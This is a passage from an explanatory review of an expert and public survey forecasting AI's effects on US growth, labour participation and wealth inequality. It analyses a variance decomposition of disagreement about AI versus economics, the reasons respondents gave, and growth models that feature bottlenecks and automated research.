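| Economists | 75.0% / 80.0% | 50.0% / 45.0% | $93,200 / $100,000 |
| AI experts | 75.0% / 80.1% | 49.6% / 40.0% | $96,000 / $95,000 |
| Superforecasters | 74.5% / 75.0% | 50.5% / 45.5% | $98,300 / $103,000 |
| General public | 75.0% / 80.0% | 53.0% / 48.0% | $93,000 / $99,000 |

The richest tenth last owned 80% of US wealth in 1939, according to the general summary by Karger and colleagues. A rise from 71% to 80% would cut everyone else's share from 29% to 20%. The average household in the top tenth now has about 22 times as much wealth as the average household below it, and at 80% it would have 36 times as much. The lower 90% could still become richer in absolute terms if total wealth per household grew by at least 44%.

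The median superforecaster expects rapid AI progress to barely change the distribution of wealth, but individual forecasts vary widely. A quarter of superforecasters expect the wealthiest 10% to see their share of wealth fall to 70% or less, while another quarter expect it to exceed 82%. Those who expect a fall may be assuming that governments will redistribute the gains.

The forecasts for labour's share vary even more. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of AI experts and a quarter of superforecasters expect workers to receive 30% of output or less by 2050.

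Economists forecast that the economy in 2050 would be 41% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but that median household income would be only 9% higher. The fall in labour's share explains part of the difference. But if workers get 45% of the larger economy instead of 52% of the smaller one, their total pay is still about 22% higher. To explain the rest, most of the extra pay would have to go to people who already earn more than the typical household. Economists may also have forecast income by extending the historical trend, without working out what their other forecasts implied for it.

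Economists don't think rapid AI progress is likely to leave the typical household poorer than today. Their low estimate of its income in 2050 under rapid progress is $83,900, above the 2023 level. The AI experts' low estimate is $77,700. Both figures include cash benefits from the government, so a household's income could stay steady even if nobody in it worked.

### Where the public is more hopeful

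The public is more optimistic than the other groups that people will keep working. In the rapid scenario, it expects labour force participation of 58.0% in 2050, at least three points above every other group, and it expects workers to receive a larger share of output. It also thinks business and analytical jobs would keep growing slightly as a share of the labour force. The public forecasts 60.0% participation in 2050 in both the slow and moderate scenarios, and also when no scenario is specified, so it seems to think that only very capable AI would affect participation.

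The public's optimism doesn't extend to wealth and income, where its forecasts are close to those of economists. Both groups expect the richest tenth to own 80% of wealth, and their forecasts for household income are within about $1,000 of each other. The public's unemployment forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario is also 6%. Superforecasters are more hopeful than the public about all three.

The public is the only group that expects the share of the labour force in care and service work to fall below today's level. In the rapid scenario, it forecasts a share of 42%, while economists forecast 57%. This may be because many people find it easier than economists do to imagine a robot waiter or an automated checkout. Yet the public also expects Americans to be slightly happier in that scenario, with average life satisfaction of 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2050, compared with 6.7 in recent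 surveys. Economists forecast 6.5.

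## Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The survey found that forecasters disagree mostly about how AI will affect the economy, which is almost the opposite of Tom Cunningham's view that they disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. The finding is hard to overturn for growth to 2030, at least for the people who took part. It is much weaker for 2050, because some disagreement about AI is counted as disagreement about economics.

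### Cunningham's argument

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham, who wrote that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought three economic questions mattered less: what effects AI is having now, how quickly it will spread, and how well its services can replace those of people.

His evidence came from published forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The forecasters clearly have different AI in mind. Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest, assumes that AI can affect 20% of US tasks and that firms will profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do every task within 20 years, and growth in their model reaches 18% a year.

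Some of the forecasts share a formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence on each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his result.

But the amount of automation doesn't explain everything. The 30-point figure comes from GATE, a model built by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. When AI has automated 40% of tasks in GATE, the world economy grows by 12% a year, about nine points faster than it has recently. Scaling Acemoglu's result up from 4.6% of tasks to 40% gives only about 0.6 points a year. Part of the remaining gap is still about AI, since Acemoglu assumes that automating a task saves just 27% of its labour cost. Part of it is economics, since GATE allows investment in computing to exceed 10% of world output. (Erdil has said he doesn't personally expect 30% growth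 in the US over the next ten years.)

Other writers attribute the dispute to similar causes. AI Frontiers traces the range of forecasts to three questions, the first being which jobs AI can automate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* notes that the building blocks of a recent growth model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. The model is therefore unlikely to persuade people who are optimistic because of how quickly AI has improved in the last couple of years.

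*The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) puts "more forecasts of economic impacts" first in its list of what the field needs. Published forecasts can't show whether people disagree about AI or about economics, because each author makes their own assumptions about both. The survey gave everyone the same three scenarios of AI progress, so it can measure the two kinds of disagreement separately.

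### Splitting the spread into four parts

The team used a **variance decomposition**. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging their squared distances from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation.

The team had fitted probability curves to each person's estimates for only two cases, the unconditional one and the rapid scenario. It therefore combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and worked out what each person would have to believe about it for their answers to be consistent.

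Now imagine drawing a growth figure at random from all these beliefs. You pick a scenario using the group's average odds, then a forecaster, then a number from that forecaster's curve. The result can vary for four reasons:

| Short name | Name in the paper | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economic uncertainty | Within scenario, within forecaster | How unsure each person is about growth even when told the scenario |
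| Economic disagreement | Within scenario, between forecasters | How far people's expected growth differs in the same scenario |
| AI uncertainty | Between scenarios, within forecaster | How unsure each person is about which scenario will happen |
| AI disagreement | Between scenarios, between forecasters | How far people's odds for the scenarios differ |

The formula adds them in the same order:

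V[Y] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V[E[Y | R, I] | R]] + E[V[E[Y | R] | I]] + V[E[E[Y | R] | I]]

Y is the outcome, such as growth, and I is the forecaster. R is 1 if the rapid scenario happens and 0 if it doesn't. V means variance, E means average, and the vertical bar means "given".

The last two terms have a simpler form. Call a forecaster's chance of the rapid scenario *p*, and call the gap between the group's expected growth in the rapid scenario and in the merged one *D*. Then:

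- AI uncertainty = D² × the average of p(1 − p)
- AI disagreement = D² × the variance of p

So AI disagreement can be tiny even when people's odds differ a lot. If everyone thinks very capable AI would add little to growth, D is small, and who is right about the odds hardly matters for growth.

### A worked example

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which show how unsure each forecaster is.

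| | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%. A gives it four times the probability that B does, so A's growth forecast gets 80% of the weight and B's gets 20%. Expected growth in the rapid scenario is then 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0, or 7.6%. In the merged scenario the weights are 40% and 60%, and expected growth is 2.24%. The gap D is 5.36 percentage points.

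Economic disagreement in the rapid scenario is the weighted squared distance of the forecasts from the group's 7.6%. A's forecast is 0.4 points above it and B's is 1.6 points below, so the result is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6², or 0.64. The same sum for the merged scenario is only 0.0384, because the two forecasts, 2.0% and 2.4%, are close.

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
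| Economic uncertainty | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Economic disagreement | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.0384 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| AI uncertainty | 5.36² × 0.165 | 4.74 | 78% |
| AI disagreement | 5.36² × 0.0225 | 0.65 | 11% |

The 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9. The 0.0225 is 0.15², since each forecaster's probability is 15 percentage points from the average.

The two AI parts add up to 89% of the total. Most of that is uncertainty, because neither A nor B knows which scenario will happen and growth depends heavily on it. If we compare only the two kinds of disagreement, AI accounts for 77%. If real forecasters resembled A and B, Cunningham would be right.

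### What the economists' answers show

Real forecasters don't look much like A and B. These are the shares for growth to 2030 and for the labour force participation rate in 2050:

| | Economic uncertainty | Economic disagreement | AI uncertainty | AI disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth to 2030** | | | | |
| Economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
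| Superforecasters | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| General public | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| **Participation rate in 2050** | | | | |
| Economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| General public | 57.8% | 40.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

In economists' growth forecasts, disagreement about economics is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. The team ran the same calculation for unemployment, household income and the wealth share of the richest tenth. Across all five outcomes, both years and every group, disagreement about AI is at most 0.8% of the total, while disagreement about economics is at least 7%.

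More than four-fifths of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 comes from individual people being unsure, rather than from disagreement between them. Telling everyone in advance which scenario will happen would remove only about 5% of the variance on average, and could increase it. The standard deviation of growth is 1.49 percentage points unconditionally, 1.36 if the rapid scenario doesn't happen, and 1.98 if it does.

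Forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 are the only ones where disagreement between people is comparable to uncertainty. Among AI experts, differences between people's forecasts for the same scenario account for more than 60% of the total variance.

### Why AI disagreement is so small

Economists disagree about AI, giving different odds for the rapid scenario. This disagreement barely affects the results because their economic forecasts differ only slightly between scenarios.

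We can calculate the gap from the published shares. The two AI parts make up 5.1% of a total variance of 2.23, or about 0.114. Dividing by 0.14 × 0.86 gives 0.95, whose square root is about 1.0. So economists expect rapid AI progress to add roughly one percentage point to growth compared with the merged scenario, while the invented forecasters expect it to add more than five.

If the economists kept their odds and their economic disagreement but had the invented pair's gap, their disagreement about AI would be about 30 times as large, because it grows with the square of the gap. It would then account for over a third of all disagreement, compared with about 2% now. Cunningham's claim would look far more reasonable, although that share is still not a majority.

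Most of the economists believe that AI's pace has little effect on growth, and the small gap reflects this economic belief. Their agreement on this point is the main reason that differing views about AI's pace explain little of their disagreement about growth.

People who expect explosive growth are rare in the sample, and Cunningham's list includes them. One participant, the superforecaster who wrote *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, expected large effects. This forecaster had learned from an earlier tournament to expect lower forecasts from others but "was still shocked by the extent of the disagreement".

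A rough calculation suggests that including more such people would not vindicate Cunningham. In it, 60 hypothetical economists give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect growth of 3.5% if it happens, while ten hypothetical enthusiasts give it a 60% chance and expect growth of 20% if it happens. Both groups expect growth of 2.5% if it doesn't. Disagreement about AI, meaning the odds of rapid progress, comes to about 1.6 squared percentage points, while disagreement about economics, meaning the effect of that progress on growth, comes to about 13.6.

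Cunningham reasonably replies that the enthusiasts may expect 20% growth because they imagine AI far beyond anything in the rapid scenario. If so, they and the economists are picturing different technologies, and the method wrongly counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI's progress, and that such beliefs could explain some, but not all, of the gap between their respondents' forecasts and the boldest ones from industry.

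### What gets counted as economics

Economic disagreement includes every reason two people might forecast different growth in the same scenario. If one economist expects a trade war and another doesn't, their forecasts will differ however AI develops. The paper's abstract is therefore not justified in attributing most of the disagreement to beliefs about the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems".

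The appendix breaks down the economic disagreement by scenario. For growth to 2030, the rapid scenario accounts for 5.6 of the economists' 16.1 percentage points of disagreement, and the merged scenario accounts for the other 10.5. For participation in 2050, the rapid scenario accounts for only 7.4 of 39.7 points. So about two-thirds of the disagreement about growth and four-fifths of that about participation concern worlds in which AI has not surpassed people by 2030.

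The merged scenario is bound to contribute more, because economists give it an 86% chance. Allowing for that, they disagree about growth roughly three times as much in the rapid scenario, measured by variance. The raw forecasts are also more spread out in that scenario. The middle half of economists expect growth to 2030 of between 1.5% and 2.2% if progress is slow, and between 2.9% and 4.5% if it is rapid. Very capable AI does seem to divide economists more than tariffs and ageing alone would. The moderate scenario also includes quite powerful AI, so some of the disagreement in the merged scenario is probably about AI's effects too.

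#### Merging slow and moderate progress

Because of the merger, the calculation misses some disagreement about AI. If one person gives slow progress a 17% chance and another gives it 60%, but both give rapid progress the same chance, the calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics.

The size of this error can be estimated. The middle half of the economists' estimates for the chance of slow progress spans 43 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 to 32 points, depending on the shape of the distribution. Their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by 0.6 points. Squaring 0.6 × 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.32 gives a variance of about 0.02 to 0.04, or 1.0% to 1.7% of the total. Adding the published 0.3% brings the share of variance due to disagreement about AI to between 1% and 2%.

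That is several times the published figure but still only about a tenth of economic disagreement. In AI experts' growth forecasts for the late 2040s, the slow and moderate medians are 1.4 points apart, and the same method adds roughly 2% to 4%, compared with economic disagreement of 31%. The merger makes the result look stronger than it is, but the result holds without it.

#### AI after 2030

The 2050 results have a more serious problem. The scenarios don't specify AI's course after 2030, so two people who both assume slow progress until then may expect very different AI in the 2040s. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ because of AI's pace, but the calculation will count the difference as disagreement about economics.

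The results are consistent with this. Between the 2030 and 2050 participation forecasts, economic disagreement rises from 11.6% to 39.7% of the total among economists and from 15.5% to 61.7% among AI experts. Nearly all of the increase comes from the merged scenario, which leaves the future course of AI most open. For AI experts, that scenario's contribution rises from 8.6% to 51.6%.

Forecasts for 2050 may also differ because people disagree about retirement, immigration or public benefits, and these differences have more time to grow by then. The survey can't separate them from disagreement about AI after 2030 because its scenarios don't describe AI in 2050. The abstract presents the finding as applying to economic effects in general, and the introduction applies it to "long-run macroeconomic outcomes", where the evidence is weakest.

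#### Different readings of the same scenario

One respondent may imagine rapid progress with excellent software and clumsy robots, while another imagines both working perfectly. Even people who interpret the text the same way may imagine different amounts of progress, because "rapid" covers any AI that exceeds the moderate description, whether barely or by a lot.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they think the effect is small. In the written explanations, respondents who departed from a scenario's text usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Respondents also wrote more about adoption delays, demographics and institutions than about exactly what AI can do.

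This is reasonable evidence that people didn't interpret the robotics in wildly different ways. It is weaker evidence about how far past the threshold they assumed AI would get, because people may not write down an assumption they don't notice making.

### Discarded and capped answers

Some people's answers implied an impossible belief about the merged scenario, namely a negative variance. The team removed them from the decomposition.

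This can happen to forecaster A, who thinks there is a 40% chance of 8% growth and a 60% chance of 2%. The difference between the scenarios alone creates a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 6², or 8.64, so A's unconditional forecast should have a standard deviation of at least 2.9 points. But suppose A wrote that growth would probably be between 3% and 6%, as people often do when they think about a typical outcome. On the fitted curve, that range gives a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. The two answers would be inconsistent whatever A believed about the merged scenario, so the team would have to drop A.

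The rule therefore tends to remove people who think rapid progress is likely and would change the economy a great deal, which lowers disagreement about AI. Not all of them were confused. The team fitted a bell curve to growth forecasts, and a single bell curve fits poorly when someone expects either 2% or 8%. The team says some inconsistencies may come from the fitting.

| | Smallest share dropped | Largest share dropped |
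|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| AI experts | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0% | 17.4% |
| General public | 22.1% | 41.8% |

The ranges cover the five outcomes and two years. For economists, the paper's text gives a range of 11% to 21%, which doesn't match its table.

According to the table, the team dropped only 7% of economists for growth to 2030. Even if all of those dropped had given rapid progress a 50% chance, disagreement about AI would only about double, to roughly 0.6%, assuming the gap between scenarios stayed the same. The economists' headline result would therefore hold. The AI experts' results are less reliable, because the team dropped 22% of them for growth to 2030 and 24% for participation in 2050, and the public's results are less reliable still.

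The team also counted growth forecasts above 10% as 10% and participation forecasts below 45% as 45%, so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the variance. But the cap affects more than a few outliers, because many of the AI experts' growth forecasts for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario reach 10%. It shrinks both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within them, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

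### Comparing people with high and low odds

Karger and colleagues also ran a second test, which doesn't use fitted curves. They split respondents by whether the probability they gave to rapid AI progress was above the median, then compared the two groups' economic forecasts. If Cunningham were right about these respondents, the forecasts should differ clearly between the groups.

| Economists' median forecast | Lower odds of rapid progress | Higher odds of rapid progress |
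|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate in 2030, unconditional | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Participation rate in 2050, unconditional | 58.0% | 60.0% |

The half of economists who think rapid progress is more likely expect somewhat faster growth than the other half, but the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. For growth to 2030, the middle half of forecasts runs from 2.0% to 2.9% in one group and from 2.0% to 3.0% in the other. When superforecasters are split the same way, both groups have a median of 2.5%. Members of the public who give rapid progress higher odds expect slower growth than the rest, 2.2% compared with 2.5%.

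The participation forecasts fit Cunningham's argument even less well. According to the survey paper, economists who give higher odds of rapid progress tend to expect lower participation. That is true for 2030, but their forecast for 2050 is two points higher, even though almost everyone agrees that rapid AI progress would reduce participation. The same reversal appears among AI experts and superforecasters. Differing views of AI's progress before 2030 therefore don't seem to explain why people disagree about work in 2050.

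People's forecasts of growth under rapid AI are a much better guide. Among the 15 economists who expect growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 in the rapid scenario, the median unconditional forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 53.3%, compared with 60.0% for the rest.

The February 2026 repeat of the survey supports the same conclusion, since its economists considered rapid progress twice as likely as those in the original survey had but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Neither comparison covers disagreement about AI after 2030, which could partly explain why those 15 economists differ from their colleagues.

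## The reasons forecasters gave and what growth models say

Economists mostly attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow adoption of AI, but also cited shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and political trouble. Growth models can produce either modest or explosive growth, depending mainly on how much essential work people must still do, which the survey's rapid scenario only partly specifies.

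### How the team analysed the written reasons

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to explain their forecasts in writing. A language model then picked out the main reasons they gave for their forecasts of GDP growth, TFP, labour force participation and wealth inequality. Members of the team read the explanations and corrected the list. A second language model tagged each mention of each reason, so the team could compare how often different groups gave it.

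The paper lists the most common reasons but doesn't give the counts, so slow adoption might have come up in 40% of economists' answers or in 80%. Counts also wouldn't show how much a reason affected a forecast, since one person who mentions slow adoption may have five years in mind and another fifty. The prizes for the best explanations may have encouraged people to list factors that barely affected their forecasts.

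Some respondents may have used a chatbot to help write their answers. The team ran an AI-text detector on the sample answers in its appendix and left out any that looked mostly AI-generated, but it doesn't mention a similar check for its counts of how often each reason came up. A reason's popularity could therefore partly reflect what chatbots tend to write about AI and growth.

The sample answers are more informative because they show how people got from a reason to a number, though an AI tool chose them for their quality and they aren't typical. One superforecaster assumed growth of 1% in 2026 and 3% in each of the next three years, which averages 2.5%. The same person forecast 8% a year for 2050, so someone who forecasts ordinary growth for 2030 may still expect AI to have a large effect later.

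### Slow adoption

Economists cited slow and uneven adoption more than any other reason for expecting modest growth from a powerful technology. They most often compared it to electricity. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they rearranged their machines, which often required a new building.

One economist wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. Another estimated that electricity, cars and personal computers each took two to four decades to raise productivity. This economist also expected AI to be quicker, because most firms can rent it through the cloud instead of building their own equipment.

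Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts well, but the late-2040s forecasts less well. If very capable AI arrived by 2030 and took two to four decades to spread, the late 2040s would be in the middle of that period, when growth should be close to its fastest. Yet in the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The economists must expect either an even slower spread or a limited total gain. One economist added that growth falls back once an industry has finished adopting a technology, so a boom in the early 2040s might be over by 2045.

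The explanations also support the earlier suspicion that some of the disagreement about 2050 is about how AI will develop after 2030. The appendix includes nine explanations of GDP forecasts, and in four of them the forecaster expected AI's abilities in 2050 to depend little on which scenario came true in 2030.

### Energy, chips and the building boom

Several economists thought the need to build infrastructure would hold AI back however quickly its abilities improved. AI needs data centres, which need chips and electricity, and robots need factories that don't exist yet.

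The survey has figures for one of these limits, electricity. AI used roughly 1% of US electricity in 2024. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 7.4% in 2030 and 15% in 2050, while AI experts and superforecasters both expect 19.5% in 2050. The economists' figures imply that AI's share grows by about 40% a year until 2030 and by less than 4% a year after that. Economists may expect this slowdown because power runs short or because chips become more efficient.

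The building boom could also prove to be an investment bubble, a risk that AI policy professionals mentioned more often than any other group. If AI disappoints, investors may stop paying for data centres, and the economy would lose spending that has recently helped it grow. One superforecaster expected this to cause at least a year of low growth in the slow scenario. This risk may partly explain why every group's growth forecast for that scenario is below the recent rate.

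### Capital deepening and the J-curve

Many respondents expected AI to raise labour productivity more than TFP. Workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, even if nobody has become more efficient at using it. Economists call this **capital deepening**, and a simple formula separates the two effects:

labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

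If capital's share is 40% and a data centre boom raises capital per hour by 5%, labour productivity rises by 2% even with no growth in TFP.

One economist noted that TFP has historically grown 0.45 times as fast as labour productivity. The economist expected this ratio to be 0.4 until 2030 and 0.5 by 2050 because of the **productivity J-curve**, the theory that official statistics at first understate a new technology's effect on productivity and later overstate it.

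If an insurer moves five of its 100 claims handlers to a project redesigning the work around AI, it processes about 5% fewer claims with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls. The redesign is a valuable investment, but statisticians don't record it as one. Once the new process works, output rises, and measured productivity rises too much because the investment behind the gain was never recorded.

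The economist estimated these errors at about 5% in the early years and 10% after 25 to 30 years, which would change a TFP forecast only slightly. The J-curve also can't explain low forecasts for the late 2040s, since by then it should be raising measured productivity.

Another economist pointed out that GDP misses some benefits. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, and if AI makes medical diagnoses cheaper, that field's measured output may even shrink.

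### Jobs, ageing and politics

When explaining their forecasts of labour force participation, economists mostly weighed the jobs AI would eliminate against the new ones it would create. Many forecasters expected losses first and a recovery later, at least if AI progress was slow or moderate. One economist thought AI would bring more people into work, because remote work and driverless taxis would help parents, older people and people with disabilities. Economists wrote more than other groups about workers who stop looking for jobs because their skills have become obsolete.

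Ageing reduces labour force participation as large generations retire, and lower immigration reduces it further because immigrants tend to be of working age. Both also slow GDP growth. A few people thought AI might extend lives so much that people could no longer afford to retire at 65, which would raise participation.

The official participation rate counts anyone who works for pay for even one hour a week, as one economist observed. Americans could therefore work far less than today without changing the rate much.

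Some respondents expected that a political reaction would slow AI down. One economist thought that no US government could tolerate unemployment above 15–20%, and that policymakers would try to keep people in work or find another way to give them an income. Others mentioned regulation, war or a popular revolt against the technology.

A few forecasters gave low estimates of growth because they feared AI could be extremely powerful. One superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2050 above 50% and the chance of human extinction, if AGI arrives, at 40%. Together these imply at least a 20% chance of extinction by AI. This person gave −100% as a low estimate of growth, as did an economist who saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Such answers are not visible in the group medians.

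### How the groups' reasons differed

The groups gave broadly similar reasons, but superforecasters were the only group whose most common reason was the historical trend, for both their GDP and TFP forecasts.

AI industry professionals and superforecasters wrote more often than the other groups about diminishing returns, where each further advance in AI adds less than the last. This emphasis would be surprising from people in the industry if they were trying to promote their own products.

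People who forecast low growth wrote more about political and economic problems than people who forecast high growth, and less about extreme outcomes in the rapid scenario. So some forecasters are pessimistic for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do, such as tariffs or lower immigration.

### Acemoglu's calculation and the middle estimates

Daron Acemoglu gets his low estimate by multiplying the share of the economy's costs spent on tasks that become cheaper by the percentage saved on each task. The result is the percentage saved across the whole economy.

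His inputs are the 4.6% of tasks that he expects firms to automate within ten years and the 27% saving on the labour cost of each one. Since labour is only a little over half of total cost, the full saving is about 14.4%:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is the total gain in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper limit and expects less than 0.53%. The evidence on savings comes mostly from easy tasks. Harder tasks depend on context and often have no clear measure of success for an AI to learn from.

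The result is small almost entirely because the 4.6% is small. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the economy would gain only about 5%. The gain also happens only once, because growth returns to its old rate after output rises.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is much higher because they use larger inputs. For example, if AI could affect 60% of tasks, and firms automated half of those at a 20% cost saving, the gain would be 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. Karger and colleagues give Aghion and Bunel's overall range as 0.5 to 1.3 points. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost to fade unless AI automates the production of new ideas.

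Another middle estimate, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, is 0.25 to 0.6 points. It allows for the **Baumol effect**. When AI makes some products cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to things AI barely affects, such as haircuts, and these hold back average productivity.

In the survey, economists forecast TFP growth 1.0 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow scenario to 2030, and 1.4 points higher in the late 2040s. These differences are near or slightly above the top of the middle estimates. Economists seem to treat very capable AI as a larger version of the technology in Acemoglu's formula and not to expect growth to generate further growth.

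### Models in which growth accelerates

In 2023 Philip Trammell (also an author of the survey) and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI can produce both goods and ideas without people. Growth behaves very differently in these models.

In an ordinary economy, there are soon too few workers to use extra machines. A second laptop adds little to what an accountant can do. If machines can do all the work themselves, each new one adds as much output as the last. Suppose $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year, and people invest a fifth of that, or $6, in more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by 6% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth doubles to 12% and stays there, whereas in Acemoglu's formula better technology raises output only once.

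Automated research adds a second feedback loop. A larger economy can pay for more AI researchers, who improve the machines, and growth speeds up further. In some of these models, output becomes infinite by a definite date. That can't happen in a real economy, so the result is best read as growth speeding up until something the model leaves out runs short.

The research loop can also die out if new ideas become harder to find. Researchers measure this with *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, a growing workforce of AI researchers more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by Ho and Whitfill, based on past progress in three areas of AI research. The survey respondents who wrote about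 diminishing returns may expect a lower *r*.

These estimates apply to AI software, but an economy also needs steel, houses and hospitals. Even if software improved very quickly, GDP growth would speed up only as far as the rest of the economy could use the improvement.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The possible obstacles they list are regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. Their forecast is closer to the survey than it sounds, because it leaves even odds of no explosion and extends 50 years past the latest date in the survey.

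### The dispute over bottlenecks

The assumption that best separates these models is how much essential work stays with people. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI makes part of the work free, everyone moves to the tasks that remain, and the economy needs all the tasks in fixed proportions:

| Share of work AI does for free | Largest possible output | Extra growth if this takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
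| 50% | 2 times today's | 2.8 points a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 9.6 points |
| 99% | 100 times | 20 points |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A bottleneck limits how large the economy can become, but the economy can still grow very fast for decades if AI takes over enough of the other work.

The same calculation also works backwards from the survey's forecasts. Economists' forecasts imply that the economy of 2050 would be 41% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, with a labour force about 7% smaller. Output per worker would be about 52% higher, as if AI had taken over a third of the work that people still do in the slow scenario. A third is a large share, but much less than "most cognitive and physical tasks", so the economists evidently expect a wide gap between what AI can do and what it actually does, even 20 years later.

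In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed recent case for bottlenecks. They studied past US growth task by task and found that machines' productivity had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Yet overall growth has stayed moderate because people still do the tasks where productivity improves slowly.

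Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". They assume an **elasticity of substitution** below one, which means that plenty of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital that automates all its paperwork still needs nurses. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

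The projections in Jones and Tonetti's paper are correspondingly low. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* quotes output 4% higher by 2040, or less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and a growth explosion that might become visible after 2100. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change.

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework but expects automation to come sooner. According to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, while the blogger expects at least 30% because of the earlier automation. Much of this dispute is about how fast AI will improve, which is what Tom Cunningham said such disputes were about.

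Others disagree about whether any bottleneck will last. Pascual Restrepo counts a task as a bottleneck only if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its value. Live piano recitals, for example, might always be left to humans without slowing car production. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical work and shows that human labour remains essential if machines can never do some vital physical task at any price. Better robots would weaken that assumption.

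*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Jones and Tonetti, even though the tasks in its model can be just as hard to substitute for one another. In this model, using AI produces data, which improves the automated tasks and helps automate new ones. Since data doesn't wear out, growth eventually explodes. This result depends on lessons from one task carrying over to others. If little carries over, AI quickly takes over a few industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

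Similar arguments apply to AI research itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly. AI must also become cheaper to run, because otherwise the number of AI systems doing research can't grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic that automation can happen fast enough to keep the hard tasks from holding back progress. But its evidence is indirect, and nobody has measured how much long experiments would slow progress.

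### Whether the rapid scenario is enough for fast growth

The rapid scenario as written meets some of the conditions for accelerating growth and leaves others open:

| Condition | What the rapid scenario specifies |
|---|---|
| AI can do research without people | Nearly met: AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| AI can produce goods and services without people | Mostly met: robots do the most skilled factory work, but people still set the overall direction |
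| AI is much cheaper than people | Unclear: computing costs can't exceed a worker's pay, but robots can cost any amount |
| There are enough chips, robots and power plants | Not specified |
| Firms and governments let AI do the work | Left to each respondent to judge |

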